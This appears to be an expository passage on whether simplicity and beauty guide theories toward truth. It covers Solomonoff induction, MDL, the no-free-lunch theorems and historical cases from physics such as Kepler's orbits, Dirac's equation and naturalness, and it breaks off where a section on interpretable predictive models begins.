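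The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, an advocate of the theory, extended it to agents that act. He writes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that Solomonoff's prior solves the problem of how to choose prior probabilities. In *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011), he describes science as the application of Occam's razor and holds that simple explanations are more likely to lead to correct predictions.

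There is a real guarantee behind this confidence, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose some computable process μ generates the data. Solomonoff's prior amounts to a weighted mixture of such processes, so it includes μ with some weight w, and M(x) is at least w × μ(x). Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + log₂ (1/w)

The left side measures how badly M predicted the sequence, and the first term on the right measures how badly someone who knew μ would have predicted it. If μ has a weight of 2^(−100), M loses at most 100 bits more than that person, however long the sequence runs, so its predictions must become about as good as that person's.

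Sterkenburg argues that simplicity contributes little to this result. The proof needs every process to have some positive weight, but simple processes don't need more than the others. If a complicated process got extra weight, M would learn it sooner and others later. Sterkenburg also shows that one can define the same family of priors without starting from program lengths, which makes it doubtful that the theory's success vindicates Occam's razor.

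Nobody can use the prior directly, because no program can calculate it. An argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that every predictor a computer can run fails on some sequence that a computer can generate. For any such predictor, a program can run it and build a sequence one bit at a time, always choosing a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The predictor then never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, however long the sequence runs. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) concludes that practical approximations lose the universal convergence that made the theory attractive.

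### The constant that depends on the language

Program length also depends on the programming language. The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin proved independently. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every sequence x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

where K_A(x) and K_B(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs for x in each language. The proof is short. One can turn any program in B into a program in A by putting a translator in front of it, and the translator has the same length whatever x is.

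A fixed constant makes almost no difference to the number of bits per symbol in a very long sequence, but with limited data it can decide the result. Suppose the translators between two languages are 1,000 bits long. A hypothesis that is 200 bits shorter than its rival in one language could be several hundred bits longer in the other, and the theorem doesn't establish which language is right. Evidence can eventually overcome an initial disadvantage, but it may take a lot of data. In the coin example, each toss favoured the biased coin by 0.029 bits, so overcoming a 1,000-bit disadvantage would take about 34,000 tosses.

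Sterkenburg adds that the theorem is reassuring only if the languages are chosen before the data are seen. Someone who has already seen the data can pick a language in which a favourite hypothesis is a single built-in instruction, and so make the difference in length as large as they like. For this reason, and because no program can find the shortest description in every case, Grünwald and most others in the field use restricted codes designed for the problem at hand. These codes are not universal, but they work in practice, and the choice of code is explicit.

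### No free lunch

Another objection comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate them with an example about oatmeal. Each morning for three days, someone guesses whether breakfast will be tasty, using only the results of earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over all eight histories, each method is wrong half the time, so expecting the pattern so far to continue does no better than expecting it to break.

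The average treats all eight histories as equally likely, which is a strong assumption. It makes each morning independent of the ones before, like tosses of a fair coin, so past mornings don't help predict the next one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no good reason to accept this assumption, and they reject the conclusion that all learning methods are equally good.

They do accept that any fixed procedure for turning data into predictions must favour some patterns over others, and will do badly in a world where the favoured patterns are absent. This applies equally to preferences for simplicity and for complexity. They answer that many standard methods have two inputs, the data and a model that the user has chosen. Mathematicians can prove that such a method does well relative to the model. No general theorem can settle whether the model suits the problem, because that depends on the problem.

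### When every hypothesis is false

MDL can also go wrong when none of the available hypotheses describes the data correctly. Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* gives an example in which more data never corrects the error.

The task is to sort examples into two classes. One good classifier is wrong 20% of the time. There are also infinitely many bad classifiers, and in one version of the problem each is wrong 35% of the time. In that version, every bad classifier is right on the 30% of examples that are easy, and its answer on each of the others is in effect an independent coin toss.

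With m examples there are about 0.7m hard ones, so a given bad classifier gets them all right with probability 2^(−0.7m). In a list of about 2^(0.7m) bad classifiers, one is therefore likely to have a perfect record by luck. Identifying that classifier takes about 0.7m bits, and it leaves no errors to record. The good classifier takes only a few bits to identify, but recording which 20% of the examples it gets wrong takes about 0.72m bits. For large samples the lucky classifier therefore has the shorter total description, so MDL selects it, even though it is wrong on 35% of new examples. More data don't help, because both description lengths grow in proportion to m. The usual Bayesian methods fail in the same way, and the error rate can come close to 36%.

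In this problem, the bad classifiers agree with one another on every easy example, so their agreement is evidence about the right answer. The statistical model does not use this information because it treats the best classifier's errors as random noise unrelated to anything else. An established theorem guarantees that the Bayesian method would have found the true hypothesis if one of the hypotheses had been exactly true.

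MDL went wrong here in how it weighed errors against complexity, not by choosing too simple a hypothesis. It chose the one that took more bits to state, because that one fitted the sample perfectly. Grünwald and Langford show that another rule in the spirit of Occam's razor avoids this mistake. The rule scores a classifier by adding its observed error rate to a penalty of √[(ln(1/P) + ln m) / 2m], where P is the classifier's prior probability. For the lucky classifier the penalty alone is about 0.49, while the good classifier's total score is little more than 0.20 in a large sample.

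The construction is artificial, and it covers only some versions of MDL and Bayesian inference. Grünwald and Langford concede that Bayesians have mostly applied this kind of model to classifiers that give graded scores, whereas their own classifiers answer only yes or no. But people often use these methods knowing that their models are wrong, and Grünwald's tutorial mentions several reports of poor results in practice.

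### A strategy for a complex world

The computer scientist Geoffrey Webb put the general objection as a question: "What good are simple models of a complex world?" Grünwald replies that minimum description length (MDL) makes no claim about how the world works. It is a strategy for learning, so it can be judged clever or stupid but not true or false.

His example is the exponential function eˣ, observed with random errors. No polynomial matches this curve exactly, so every hypothesis on the list is false, and the truth is infinitely complex in polynomial terms. With few observations, MDL selects a polynomial of low degree. As observations accumulate, it selects higher degrees, and the chosen curve gets closer to eˣ. Someone who began with the best-fitting polynomial of any degree would match the early observations perfectly but might predict the next ones very badly.

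It is easier to detect that a model is too simple than that it is too complex. A small family of curves offers few chances to fit noise, so the error of its best curve on the data in hand is a fair guide to that curve's error on new data, and the user can see that it is only roughly right. A large family can fit almost anything, so its best curve may fit the data in hand very well and still be useless for prediction. With a small sample, a simple model is therefore useful even if it is wrong, because the user gets a reliable estimate of its error.

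*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) describes a later form of the theory that replaces prior probabilities with more general "luckiness functions". The name fits Grünwald's view that a learner who favours certain hypotheses learns faster if the data happen to suit those hypotheses, and needs more data if they don't.

### Other defences of simplicity

The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that simplicity matters because it improves predictions. They relied on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike for estimating how well a model will predict new data from the same source. The estimate is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model's best-fitting version assigns to the existing data, minus 1 (about 1.4 bits) for each adjustable parameter.

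For 60 heads in 100 tosses, Akaike's method gives the biased coin a score of 97.1 + 1.4 = 98.5 bits. This is lower than the fair coin's 100, so the method chooses the biased coin, whereas MDL chose the fair coin on the same evidence. The methods differ because they have different aims. Akaike's penalty stays the same however large the sample, so if the coin is fair, his method will still choose the biased coin about one time in six. This does little harm to predictions, because the estimated bias will be close to one half, but it is an error if the goal is to learn whether the coin is fair.

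Forster and Sober also pointed out a logical obstacle to calling simpler models more probable. Every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term is zero. The claim that the truth is a straight line therefore implies that it is a parabola of some kind, so the first claim can't be more probable than the second. A Bayesian can avoid this problem by comparing a squared term of exactly zero with one that isn't zero. But the Bayesian must then assign a probability to exactly zero, and logic doesn't determine what that probability should be.

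In other work, Sober argues that there is no single justification for simplicity, and that where it is a good guide, this is because of particular facts about the subject. Biologists often reconstruct family trees by choosing the one that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. This works well when changes are rare. In 1978 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein showed that if some branches evolve much faster than others, the method can select the wrong tree, with increasing certainty as data accumulate. Likewise, the simple explanation in the museum clock example was more likely only when faults were rare. On Sober's view, someone who prefers the simpler of two answers should be able to say which background fact makes simplicity informative.

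The philosopher Kevin Kelly defends Occam's razor without assuming anything about how likely simple worlds are. Suppose physicists want to know how many kinds of particle exist. An experiment may reveal a new kind at any time, but no experiment can show that there are no more. A physicist who follows Occam's razor gives the number found so far and revises it only when a new kind appears. Suppose another physicist has seen two kinds but says there are three. If no third kind turns up, this physicist must eventually go back to two or risk being wrong for ever. A third kind might then appear and force a return to three. This physicist would have changed answers twice, while the one following Occam's razor would have changed only once, from two to three.

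Kelly proves that, in settings like this, favouring the simplest answer compatible with the evidence minimises the worst-case number of such reversals. He compares it to telling a lost driver to take the motorway, which can be the best advice even from someone who doesn't know where the driver lives. The proof doesn't show that the current answer is right. There may well be a third particle, in which case the physicist who says there are two is wrong until it appears.

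These defences justify simplicity for different purposes, and only Sober's connects it directly with truth, and then only when the background facts are favourable. A reviewer with two answers that fit the evidence equally well has some reason to start with the simpler one. If the more complex answer has passed tests that the simpler one failed, that counts in its favour under both MDL and Akaike's method, and may well outweigh its added complexity.

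### Short descriptions and elegant ones

All of this concerns simplicity that can be quantified. Hutter suggests that scientists' taste for elegant theories usually matches some abstract notion of simplicity, and distinguishes it from a taste for theories that are easy to calculate with. But the mathematicians Inglis and Aberdein surveyed hardly linked elegance with simplicity. Description length also differs from both elegance and legibility in ways that matter to a reader.

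A very short program can be impossible to follow. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a program for a Turing machine, an idealised computer, that has only ten entries in its table of instructions. Started on a blank tape, it runs for 47,176,870 steps and then stops. Few hypotheses have a shorter description, but nobody could tell from reading the table that the program ever stops. Description length doesn't measure how long a program takes to run or how hard its behaviour is to predict. Similarly, deleting the comments from ordinary software and replacing every name with a single letter makes it shorter but harder to check.

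Extra length can also make an argument easier to check. Adding a check that each divisor isn't zero would lengthen the false proof that 1 = 2, but it would expose the mistake. Worked examples, repeated definitions and intermediate steps all add bits, and they often help the reader.

How short an argument seems to an expert also depends on the expert's language. A mathematician can say "group" or "continuous" in one word because earlier mathematicians defined those ideas. An argument that needs new concepts has to spell them out, so it will seem longer than an equally good one that uses familiar concepts. This difference is the human counterpart of the constant in the invariance theorem, and it is largest for a method that nobody has seen before.

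## Has beauty been a reliable guide in physics?

Physicists have made stronger claims for beauty than most other scientists have. Some of the most successful have held that a beautiful equation is probably right even before anyone has tested it. Beauty helped physicists find several correct theories, but it also led them to expect circular orbits, laws that look the same in a mirror, and particles that the Large Hadron Collider has not found. Nobody has compiled a record that would show whether beautiful theories succeed more often than plain ones.

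### The case for beauty

In *The Evolution of the Physicist's Picture of Nature* (1963), Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, argued that beauty in an equation matters more than agreement with experiment, because a mismatch may come from some minor feature that nobody yet understands. His example was Erwin Schrödinger, who found an equation for the electron by looking for a beautiful generalisation of earlier work on waves. When Schrödinger applied it to hydrogen, the results disagreed with measurement, and he dropped the work for some months. He then published a rougher version that ignored relativity and did fit. Physicists later traced the mismatch to the electron's spin, which nobody had known about. Dirac thought Schrödinger would have published the more accurate equation sooner if he had been more confident in it.

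The story supports Dirac less well than he suggested, because the measurements that discouraged Schrödinger had revealed a real fault in his original equation. That equation, now called the Klein–Gordon equation, describes particles without spin. Applied to the electron, it predicts a spread in one group of hydrogen's energy levels that is about 2.7 times too large, and physicists needed a different equation to get those levels right.

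Dirac found that different equation himself in 1928, and it is a better example. His taste led him to the right equation, but also to a misinterpretation of it that lasted about a year. He wanted to describe the electron in a way that obeyed special relativity and treated time and space alike. His equation gave the electron's spin and the strength of its magnetism, although he had assumed neither. It also had solutions with negative energy, which seemed to make no sense. In 1930 Dirac proposed that a gap among the negative-energy states would look like a positively charged particle. He identified this particle with the proton, partly because he liked the idea that all matter might come from one basic kind of particle. Other physicists objected that the gap had to have the same mass as an electron, whereas a proton is about 1,836 times as heavy. In 1931 Dirac gave way and predicted a new particle,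 the positron, which Carl Anderson found among cosmic-ray tracks in 1932.

General relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, is the other famous success. When Einstein completed it in 1915, it explained a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 seconds of arc per century that Newton's theory could not, and it had no constant he could adjust to force the agreement. It also predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 seconds of arc, twice the Newtonian figure. Measurements during the eclipse of 1919 favoured the larger figure. Einstein said that if they hadn't, he would have felt sorry for God. The John Templeton Foundation's *How Beauty Leads Us to Scientific Truth* cites this remark as a sign of how far physicists trust beauty. The theory also shows that physicists don't equate elegance with easy mathematics. According to PBS's *The Truth About Beauty in Physics*, most who study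 its equations closely find them supremely elegant, though they are notoriously complex.

Einstein relied on physical requirements as well as beauty when he developed general relativity. He required the theory to reproduce Newton's results where gravity is weak and to explain why all bodies fall at the same rate, which ruled out most of the alternatives. He later spent about thirty years trying, without success, to unite gravity with electromagnetism. In that work he had fewer facts to constrain him and put more trust in mathematical beauty.

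Beauty can also lead to a precise prediction that experiments can test. By the early 1960s physicists had discovered dozens of short-lived particles with no obvious order. Murray Gell-Mann sorted many of them into geometric patterns, using their electric charge and a property he called strangeness. Michael Strevens, in *The War Against Beauty*, describes how Gell-Mann heard at a conference in July 1962 about two new particles that would fill all but one of the ten places in one pattern. Gell-Mann then predicted the charge, strangeness and mass of the missing particle. In modern figures, the pattern's first three rows have evenly spaced masses of about 1.23, 1.38 and 1.53 GeV (a proton's mass is 0.94 GeV), so the particle in the fourth row should have a mass near 1.68 GeV. Experimenters in New York found the particle, the omega-minus, in 1964, and its mass is 1.67 GeV.

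The pattern led Gell-Mann to propose that these particles consist of quarks, and physicists now accept that proposal. But the symmetry he admired is only approximate, and exists because three of the six kinds of quark happen to be light. A beautiful pattern can therefore be a reliable guide to new facts without being a basic feature of nature.

Frank Wilczek, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the force that holds quarks together, followed a similar method. In *Examples of Beauty and Truth in Science* (Why Are We Here?), he recalls guessing that the equations for this force would be a beautiful generalisation of those of electromagnetism, then working out the consequences and checking them against nature. He defends the approach in *Beauty Is Physics' Secret Weapon* (Nautilus). He argues that everyday experience is a poor guide to the very small and the very large, and that experiments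 there are difficult and expensive, so physicists need another way to choose which ideas to pursue.

Steven Weinberg offered an explanation of why beauty might be a useful guide in physics. In a passage quoted in *Reflecting on beauty* (Jevtić, Kostić and Maksimović, 2024), he compared the physicist to a trainer who calls a racehorse beautiful. The trainer is expressing a factual opinion that this is the kind of horse that wins races, based on judgements that are hard to put into words. Weinberg thought physicists had acquired their taste in much the same way, by seeing over generations which kinds of idea succeeded. On this account, beauty is a summary of past evidence, so how far to trust it depends on how much evidence physicists have seen and whether the new problem resembles the earlier ones.

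### Circles, solids and ellipses

In 1596 Johannes Kepler thought he had discovered why there were exactly six planets. There are only five regular solids, shapes like the cube whose faces are identical regular polygons. Kepler imagined each planet moving within a spherical shell and fitted one solid into each of the five gaps between shells.

The scheme makes definite predictions, because each solid fixes the ratio between the radii of the spheres around and inside it. Kepler put a tetrahedron between Jupiter and Mars, which requires a ratio of 3. By modern measurements, Jupiter's least distance from the Sun is 2.97 times Mars's greatest distance, which is a close fit. But the dodecahedron between Mars and Earth requires a ratio of 1.26, and the actual ratio is 1.36. The octahedron between Venus and Mercury requires 1.73, and the actual ratio is 1.54. In 1781 William Herschel discovered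 a seventh planet, Uranus. The scheme would have needed a sixth regular solid to include it, and only five exist.

Astronomers' attachment to circles lasted much longer. Aristotle had taught that heavenly bodies move at constant speed along circles or combinations of circles. Around AD 150 Ptolemy relaxed this rule to fit the observations better, by letting a planet move at a constant rate as seen from the equant, a point away from the centre of its circle. McAllister (1996), in *Beauty & Revolution in Science*, argues that Nicolaus Copernicus set out mainly to get rid of the equant and restore uniform circular motion. Copernicus's system of 1543 predicted the planets' positions no better than Ptolemy's and was hardly simpler to use. Finding a single planet's position took only about six of Ptolemy's circles, while Copernicus's system required the circles for the Earth as well as those for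 the planet, although historians have often contrasted Ptolemy's total of eighty or so circles with Copernicus's thirty or so.

Copernicus was right that the Earth moves around the Sun, but wrong about uniform circular motion, the principle that had attracted him. Planets speed up as they approach the Sun, and the equant, which he objected to, approximates this change in speed well.

Kepler gave up circular orbits because they didn't fit Tycho Brahe's measurements of Mars, the most accurate of the time. A circle was too wide at the sides by a little over half a percent, and an oval he had tried was too narrow by about a quarter of a percent. An ellipse lay in between, and he published it in 1609. His friend David Fabricius had already objected that abolishing circular motion seemed more absurd the more he thought about it, and had suggested keeping the circle and correcting it with a second,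 smaller one. Galileo, who knew Kepler's work, still wrote in 1632 that only circular motion suited the heavenly bodies.

McAllister documents the case of Peter Crüger, an astronomer and professor in Danzig who in 1624 rejected Kepler's account of Mars and hoped that God would provide another. In 1627 Kepler published tables of predicted planetary positions, which proved accurate. By 1629 Crüger was studying the theory behind the tables and wrote that the elliptical orbits no longer repelled him.

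In 1687 Isaac Newton showed that elliptical orbits follow from a force that weakens with the square of the distance, a law that most physicists find more beautiful than any arrangement of circles. A defender of beauty can therefore argue that Kepler's contemporaries should have looked for it in the law behind the orbits, not in their shape. But nobody could have used that law to judge Kepler's ellipses in 1609. An ugly result may have an elegant cause, and rejecting the result for its ugliness can delay the discovery of that cause.

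### The mirror test

Until the 1950s, most physicists assumed that the laws of nature don't distinguish between left and right, so that the mirror image of any possible process is also possible. They had good evidence of this for electromagnetism and the force that binds atomic nuclei. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang pointed out that nobody had tested it for the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay.

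Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues carried out the test by cooling radioactive cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, applying a magnetic field to line up the nuclei's spins, and counting the electrons that came out in each direction. A mirror parallel to the spin axis reverses the spin but not the direction in which electrons travel along the axis. If the law were the same in the mirror, equal numbers of electrons would emerge in both directions along the axis. Wu's team reported in 1957 that more came out in the direction opposite to the spin. Wolfgang Pauli, a leading theorist at the time, had been willing to bet a large sum against this result.

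Many physicists then expected a weaker symmetry to hold, one that combines mirror reflection with swapping matter for antimatter. In 1964 James Cronin, Val Fitch and their colleagues showed that this symmetry fails too, in about one in 500 decays of a particle called the long-lived neutral kaon. A still weaker symmetry, which also reverses the direction of time, has passed every test so far. Symmetry remains central to particle physics, but physicists had to learn from experiment which symmetries hold.

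### Unifying the forces

The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, describes three forces with three separate symmetries. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow showed that a single larger symmetry, SU(5), could contain all three. The particles of each family fit neatly into it, and it explains why the proton's charge exactly balances the electron's, a balance the Standard Model assumes.

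SU(5) also allows quarks to turn into lighter particles, so protons should eventually decay. Early estimates put the proton's average lifetime at around 10³⁰ years, and hardly any went much above 10³¹. Physicists can test this by watching many protons at once. In the 1980s, a detector in the United States ruled out the simplest version of the theory. A later detector, Super-Kamiokande in Japan, monitors about 7.5 × 10³³ protons in a tank of water. If protons lasted 10³¹ years on average, about 750 of these would decay each year. In 2020 the Super-Kamiokande team, having seen no convincing decay of the kind SU(5) favours, reported that a proton would take at least 2.4 × 10³⁴ years on average to decay in that way.

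Larger symmetries can accommodate longer lifetimes, so these results don't refute unification in general, but they make it harder to call the idea simple. Branahl (2024), in *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Aesthetics in Particle Physics*, notes that one popular successor, SO(10), needs 45 force-carrying particles, and asks whether such a theory is still economical. He distinguishes two demands that physicists often confuse. One is to prefer the simpler of two theories that explain the same facts, which has served science well. The other is to insist that an accepted theory be replaced by a simpler one even when none exists. Stephen Hawking made the second demand when he called the Standard Model ugly because it depends on 24 numbers that nobody can derive. Branahl argues that the history of physics gives little support for this demand, since successive theories of matter have required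 more elaborate mathematics.

### Naturalness and the missing superpartners

From about 1980, many physicists expected new particles because of an idea called naturalness, which holds that a theory's basic numbers should not have to cancel one another almost perfectly. The mass of the Higgs boson seems to break this rule. Its observed value comes from a starting value plus a correction from other particles:

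(observed mass)² = (starting mass)² + correction

The correction grows with the square of the highest energy at which the theory still holds. If the Standard Model holds up to about 10¹⁹ GeV, where quantum effects of gravity should become important, the correction is around 10³⁶ GeV². The square of the observed mass, 125 GeV, is only about 16,000 GeV². So the starting value would have to cancel the correction to more than 30 digits.

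Supersymmetry removes the problem by giving every known particle a heavier partner, whose contribution to the correction has the opposite sign. The heavier the partners are, the larger the remaining correction, so the cancellation looks natural only if they aren't much heavier than the Higgs boson. Many physicists therefore expected the Large Hadron Collider to find some of them at masses below about 1,000 GeV, but it has found none. In the simplest scenarios, data recorded from 2015 to 2018 exclude partners of the gluon up to roughly 2,300 GeV and partners of the top quark up to roughly 1,200 GeV. Lighter partners could still exist if their decays are hard to detect.

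Whether supersymmetry seems elegant also depends on what one counts. It adds only one principle, but it doubles the number of kinds of particle and, as Branahl points out, can introduce up to 105 adjustable numbers, far more than the 24 that Hawking found ugly.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder made naturalness the main target of her 2018 book *Lost in Math*. On the podcast Beauty at Work, she says that when she looked into the idea, it turned out to be basically a "beauty ideal" with no further reason behind it. Her central objection is that calling a near-perfect cancellation too unlikely to be chance requires knowing how probable each value of the constants was to begin with. We can't measure those probabilities because we have only one universe and one set of constants. Physicists have to assume them, much as they would choose a prior in Bayesian statistics, and the assumption is just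 as open to dispute. Hossenfelder also argues that physicists who share a taste, and who decide which research to fund and publish, will tend to reinforce it in one another.

Some of naturalness's defenders agree that beauty would be a poor reason to believe in it. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) argues that the principle would be useless if it were purely aesthetic. Many physicists see it as a claim about nature, which is that what happens at everyday energies should not depend delicately on details at enormously higher ones. Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee successfully used similar reasoning in 1974 to estimate the mass of the charm quark at about 1.5 GeV, shortly before experimenters found particles containing it. But the energy of empty space is dozens of orders of magnitude smaller than a natural value would be, so the principle had a serious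 known failure before the collider started.

Supersymmetry had other attractions. It makes the strengths of the three forces meet at a single high energy, which they narrowly fail to do without it, and it supplies a candidate for dark matter. *Lost in Math?* (2019), a review of Hossenfelder's book, answers her broader argument by saying that looking for an elegant or simple formulation is often a good way to approach an intractable problem, but it accepts that judgements of whole theories depend heavily on history. That concession seems right, and it leaves room for using beauty to choose what to work on. The collider's results count against the stronger belief that the particles had to be within reach.

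### The theory Dirac thought ugly

Quantum electrodynamics (QED) describes how light and electrically charged matter interact. Early calculations kept producing infinities. For example, the electron's own electric field seemed to add an infinite amount to its mass. In the late 1940s physicists got round this with a method called renormalisation. Nobody can observe an electron without its field, so they used the measured mass for the electron and its field together and never calculated the two contributions separately. The infinities then disappeared from the predictions.

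In his 1963 article, Dirac wrote that this procedure would be reasonable if the corrections were small, but that it makes no sense when they are infinite. He acknowledged that the results matched experiment to many significant figures, but suspected this was a fluke.

The agreement has since become much closer. Dirac's equation of 1928 gives the electron's magnetic strength as exactly 1 in a standard unit. Polykarp Kusch and Henry Foley measured about 1.0012 in 1947. Julian Schwinger calculated the first correction from QED as α/2π, or about 0.00116, where α is a constant of about 1/137 that measures the strength of electromagnetism. Later corrections take far more work, and the fifth set alone requires evaluating 12,672 diagrams. In 2023 a team at Northwestern University measured the value as 1.00115965218059, with an uncertainty of 13 in the last two digits. Theory and experiment agree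 to about one part in a trillion. Physicists can't yet test the theory much more precisely this way, because the best separate measurements of α disagree slightly.

Like Dirac, Niels Bohr hoped for something better. Orzel recalls in *Beauty Is a Trap?* that Bohr more or less openly wanted the difficulties with infinities to force a radical revision of the laws of physics. Tedious mathematics, much of it fairly conventional, solved the problem by showing that the infinities were of the right kind to cancel. Orzel suggests that Bohr and others looked in the wrong place because a revolution would have been more exciting.

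Physicists' opinion of renormalisation has changed since then. In the 1970s Kenneth Wilson and others explained it as a way of describing what happens at one scale without knowing what happens at much smaller ones. Physicists even began to favour theories of the other forces in which the infinities could be removed. Dirac may still be right that QED is not the final theory, since it probably breaks down at extremely high energies. But if he had judged QED by beauty alone, he would have discarded one of the most accurate theories in science.

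### How physicists acquire their taste

McAllister's general explanation for such changes of taste is what he calls the aesthetic induction. A scientific community values each aesthetic property of theories, such as symmetry or being easy to picture, in proportion to the recent empirical success of theories that had it. Most scientists do this without noticing. When a theory succeeds, they come to find its properties attractive and look for them in new theories. A property loses its appeal when theories that have it start to fail.

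On this view taste always lags behind evidence, which explains the reception of Kepler's ellipses. Astronomers disliked them at first, but most gradually set their objections aside after the tables proved accurate. McAllister finds the same sequence in quantum theory. Nineteenth-century physics had taught physicists to expect laws that were deterministic and easy to visualise. Quantum theory was neither, and Einstein and Max Planck never fully accepted it despite its success. Relativity was deterministic and had the kinds of symmetry physicists already valued, so in McAllister's account it was less of a break with earlier physics.

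Weinberg and McAllister both think that scientists learn their taste in theories from past successes, but they draw different conclusions. McAllister argues that this way of forming taste is reasonable, because if some aesthetic property does go with truth, learning from past successes is at least as likely to find it as any other method. But he sees little evidence that scientists have found such a property yet, because if they had, the benefit of choosing theories by it would be obvious. He also rejects the argument that symmetrical phenomena call for symmetrical theories, because a true theory of snowflakes must include their six-fold symmetry but can itself have any form.

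One objection to the aesthetic induction is that it seems to predict that simplicity and symmetry would go in and out of favor, but both have stayed popular for most of the history of science. McAllister could answer that the meanings of these words have changed. The symmetry of a circle, which Copernicus admired, is very different from that of SU(5). Another possibility is that people come to like what they see often. Familiarity would then explain part of the change in taste, and a theory's success would matter mainly because it makes the theory familiar.

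Trained taste is likely to be most reliable when a new problem resembles old ones. Physicists had solid evidence for mirror symmetry in electromagnetism and the strong force, but it failed when they extended it to the weak force. Weinberg's horse trainer can also check his judgment against the next race. When experiments take decades, as the search for superpartners has, physicists can go a long time without finding out that their taste is wrong.

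### Why famous successes mislead

The table sets out the main cases, with the date of each judgement relative to the evidence that settled it.

| Aesthetic judgement | When physicists or astronomers made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Planets move uniformly on circles (Copernicus) | 1543, before Brahe's data | Wrong, though the Earth does orbit the Sun |
| Five regular solids separate six planets (Kepler) | 1596, before accurate distances | Wrong |
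| Elliptical orbits are absurd (Fabricius) | 1607, before Kepler's tables of 1627 | Wrong |
| General relativity is too beautiful to fail (Einstein) | After Mercury's drift was known, around the 1919 eclipse | Right so far |
| The electron's equation should treat time and space alike (Dirac) | 1928, before the positron | Right |
| Nature does not distinguish left from right | Before the 1957 test of the weak force | Wrong for the weak force |
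| A gap in a pattern of ten must have a particle in it (Gell-Mann) | 1962, before the 1964 discovery | Right |
| One symmetry, SU(5), unites three forces | 1974, before large searches for proton decay | Simplest version wrong |
| The Higgs mass should be natural, so superpartners are light | From about 1980, before the collider | None found |
| Renormalised QED is too ugly to last (Dirac) | 1963, after close agreement with experiment | Agreement is now far closer |

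One can't calculate a success rate from these famous cases, because people forget most failed theories, including beautiful ones. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are knotted rings in an invisible fluid, like smoke rings in air. Different knots would be different elements, and the rings would last forever because nothing can break a vortex in a frictionless fluid. Leading physicists worked on the idea for about twenty years, but few people outside the history of science have heard of it.

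This distortion can be large. Suppose physicists propose 100 theories they find beautiful and 100 they find plain, and five of each kind prove correct. The beautiful theories were no more likely to be right. But textbooks mostly describe the ten successes, and by then physicists may have come to see four of the five plain ones as beautiful, so nine of the ten would seem beautiful. To avoid this, someone would have to record how beautiful physicists found many theories before the decisive evidence came in, and keep track of the ones that failed. Even then, beautiful theories might do better partly because more people worked on them.

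Strevens thinks the successes are too frequent and too important to ignore. He proposes a scorebook that would rank styles of aesthetic reasoning by their record in each field, and he gives a good reason for separating the fields. In the 1820s and 1830s, many British naturalists believed that every group of animals divides into five subgroups, which divide into five again. Where they knew of only three, they predicted that explorers would find the other two. They were wrong, because nothing in evolution makes groups divide into fives. Gell-Mann also reasoned from a gap in a pattern, and he was right. The naturalists had much the same sense that a pattern should be complete, so that sense can't have been what made his prediction reliable. Gell-Mann also had the particles' measured charges and masses, and a rule that connected them.

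### Are the laws of physics unusually simple?

If the laws of nature are simple, a taste for simplicity should help physicists find them. Some philosophers go further and treat the expectation of simple laws as a basic principle of reasoning. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses Chen's proposal that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws. It doubts that assuming a simple world helps much, because what counts as simple depends on the language used.

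*Statistical Patterns in the Equations of Physics* (Constantin, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) counts how often each symbol or operation appears in about 1,100 formulas from four collections, including the Feynman lectures and a handbook of physics. Variables, numbers, multiplication and division are the most common, while functions such as logarithms and cosines are rare. In three of the collections, frequency falls with rank r roughly as e^(−r/3), so each item is about 72% as common as the one ranked above it. Random formulas do not show this pattern.

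This means that physics formulas are unusual, but not that they are unusually short, because Constantin and colleagues gave their random formulas the same range of lengths as the real ones. They also suggest ordinary causes for part of the pattern. The units on both sides of an equation have to match, which favours multiplication and division, and logarithms apply only to quantities without units. Physicists also prefer familiar forms and invent compact names for expressions they use often, and handbook compilers choose formulas that readers can use.

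There may still be a physical reason why simple laws work well in some areas. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) points out that physicists could often discover laws one scale at a time, because what happens at one scale hardly depends on the details at another. An astronomer can predict an orbit without knowing what a planet is made of. In many materials, though, the behaviour of electrons doesn't separate by scale in this way, and there may be no elegant theory to find. Sober says a preference for simplicity needs this sort of background fact, and whether scales separate varies even within physics.

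Constantin and colleagues propose a way to separate nature's contribution from that of human habit. A program would evolve formulas, judging them only by how well they fit physical data, and researchers would then check whether the same pattern appeared. The team reports that preliminary experiments suggest it does. Even a full version of the test would leave out much of what physicists admire if it used only the kind of formula the team collected. They excluded laws that contain derivatives or integrals, such as Schrödinger's equation, Dirac's equation and the equations of general relativity.

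## Do simple predictive models match complex ones in accuracy?

A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will repay has less reason than a physicist to hope for a simple rule, because repayment depends on many things that nobody recorded. The bank needs a model, which is a rule or program that turns facts about a borrower into a prediction. Researchers call a model interpretable if a person can read how it works, and a black box if its calculation is too complicated for outsiders to follow or its owner keeps it secret. Statisticians and computer scientists have argued for more than twenty years about whether interpretable models have to be less accurate. The loss in accuracy is often small when the data fit in a table with meaningful columns, such as age and income, but it is large for images and language.

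### Trees and forests

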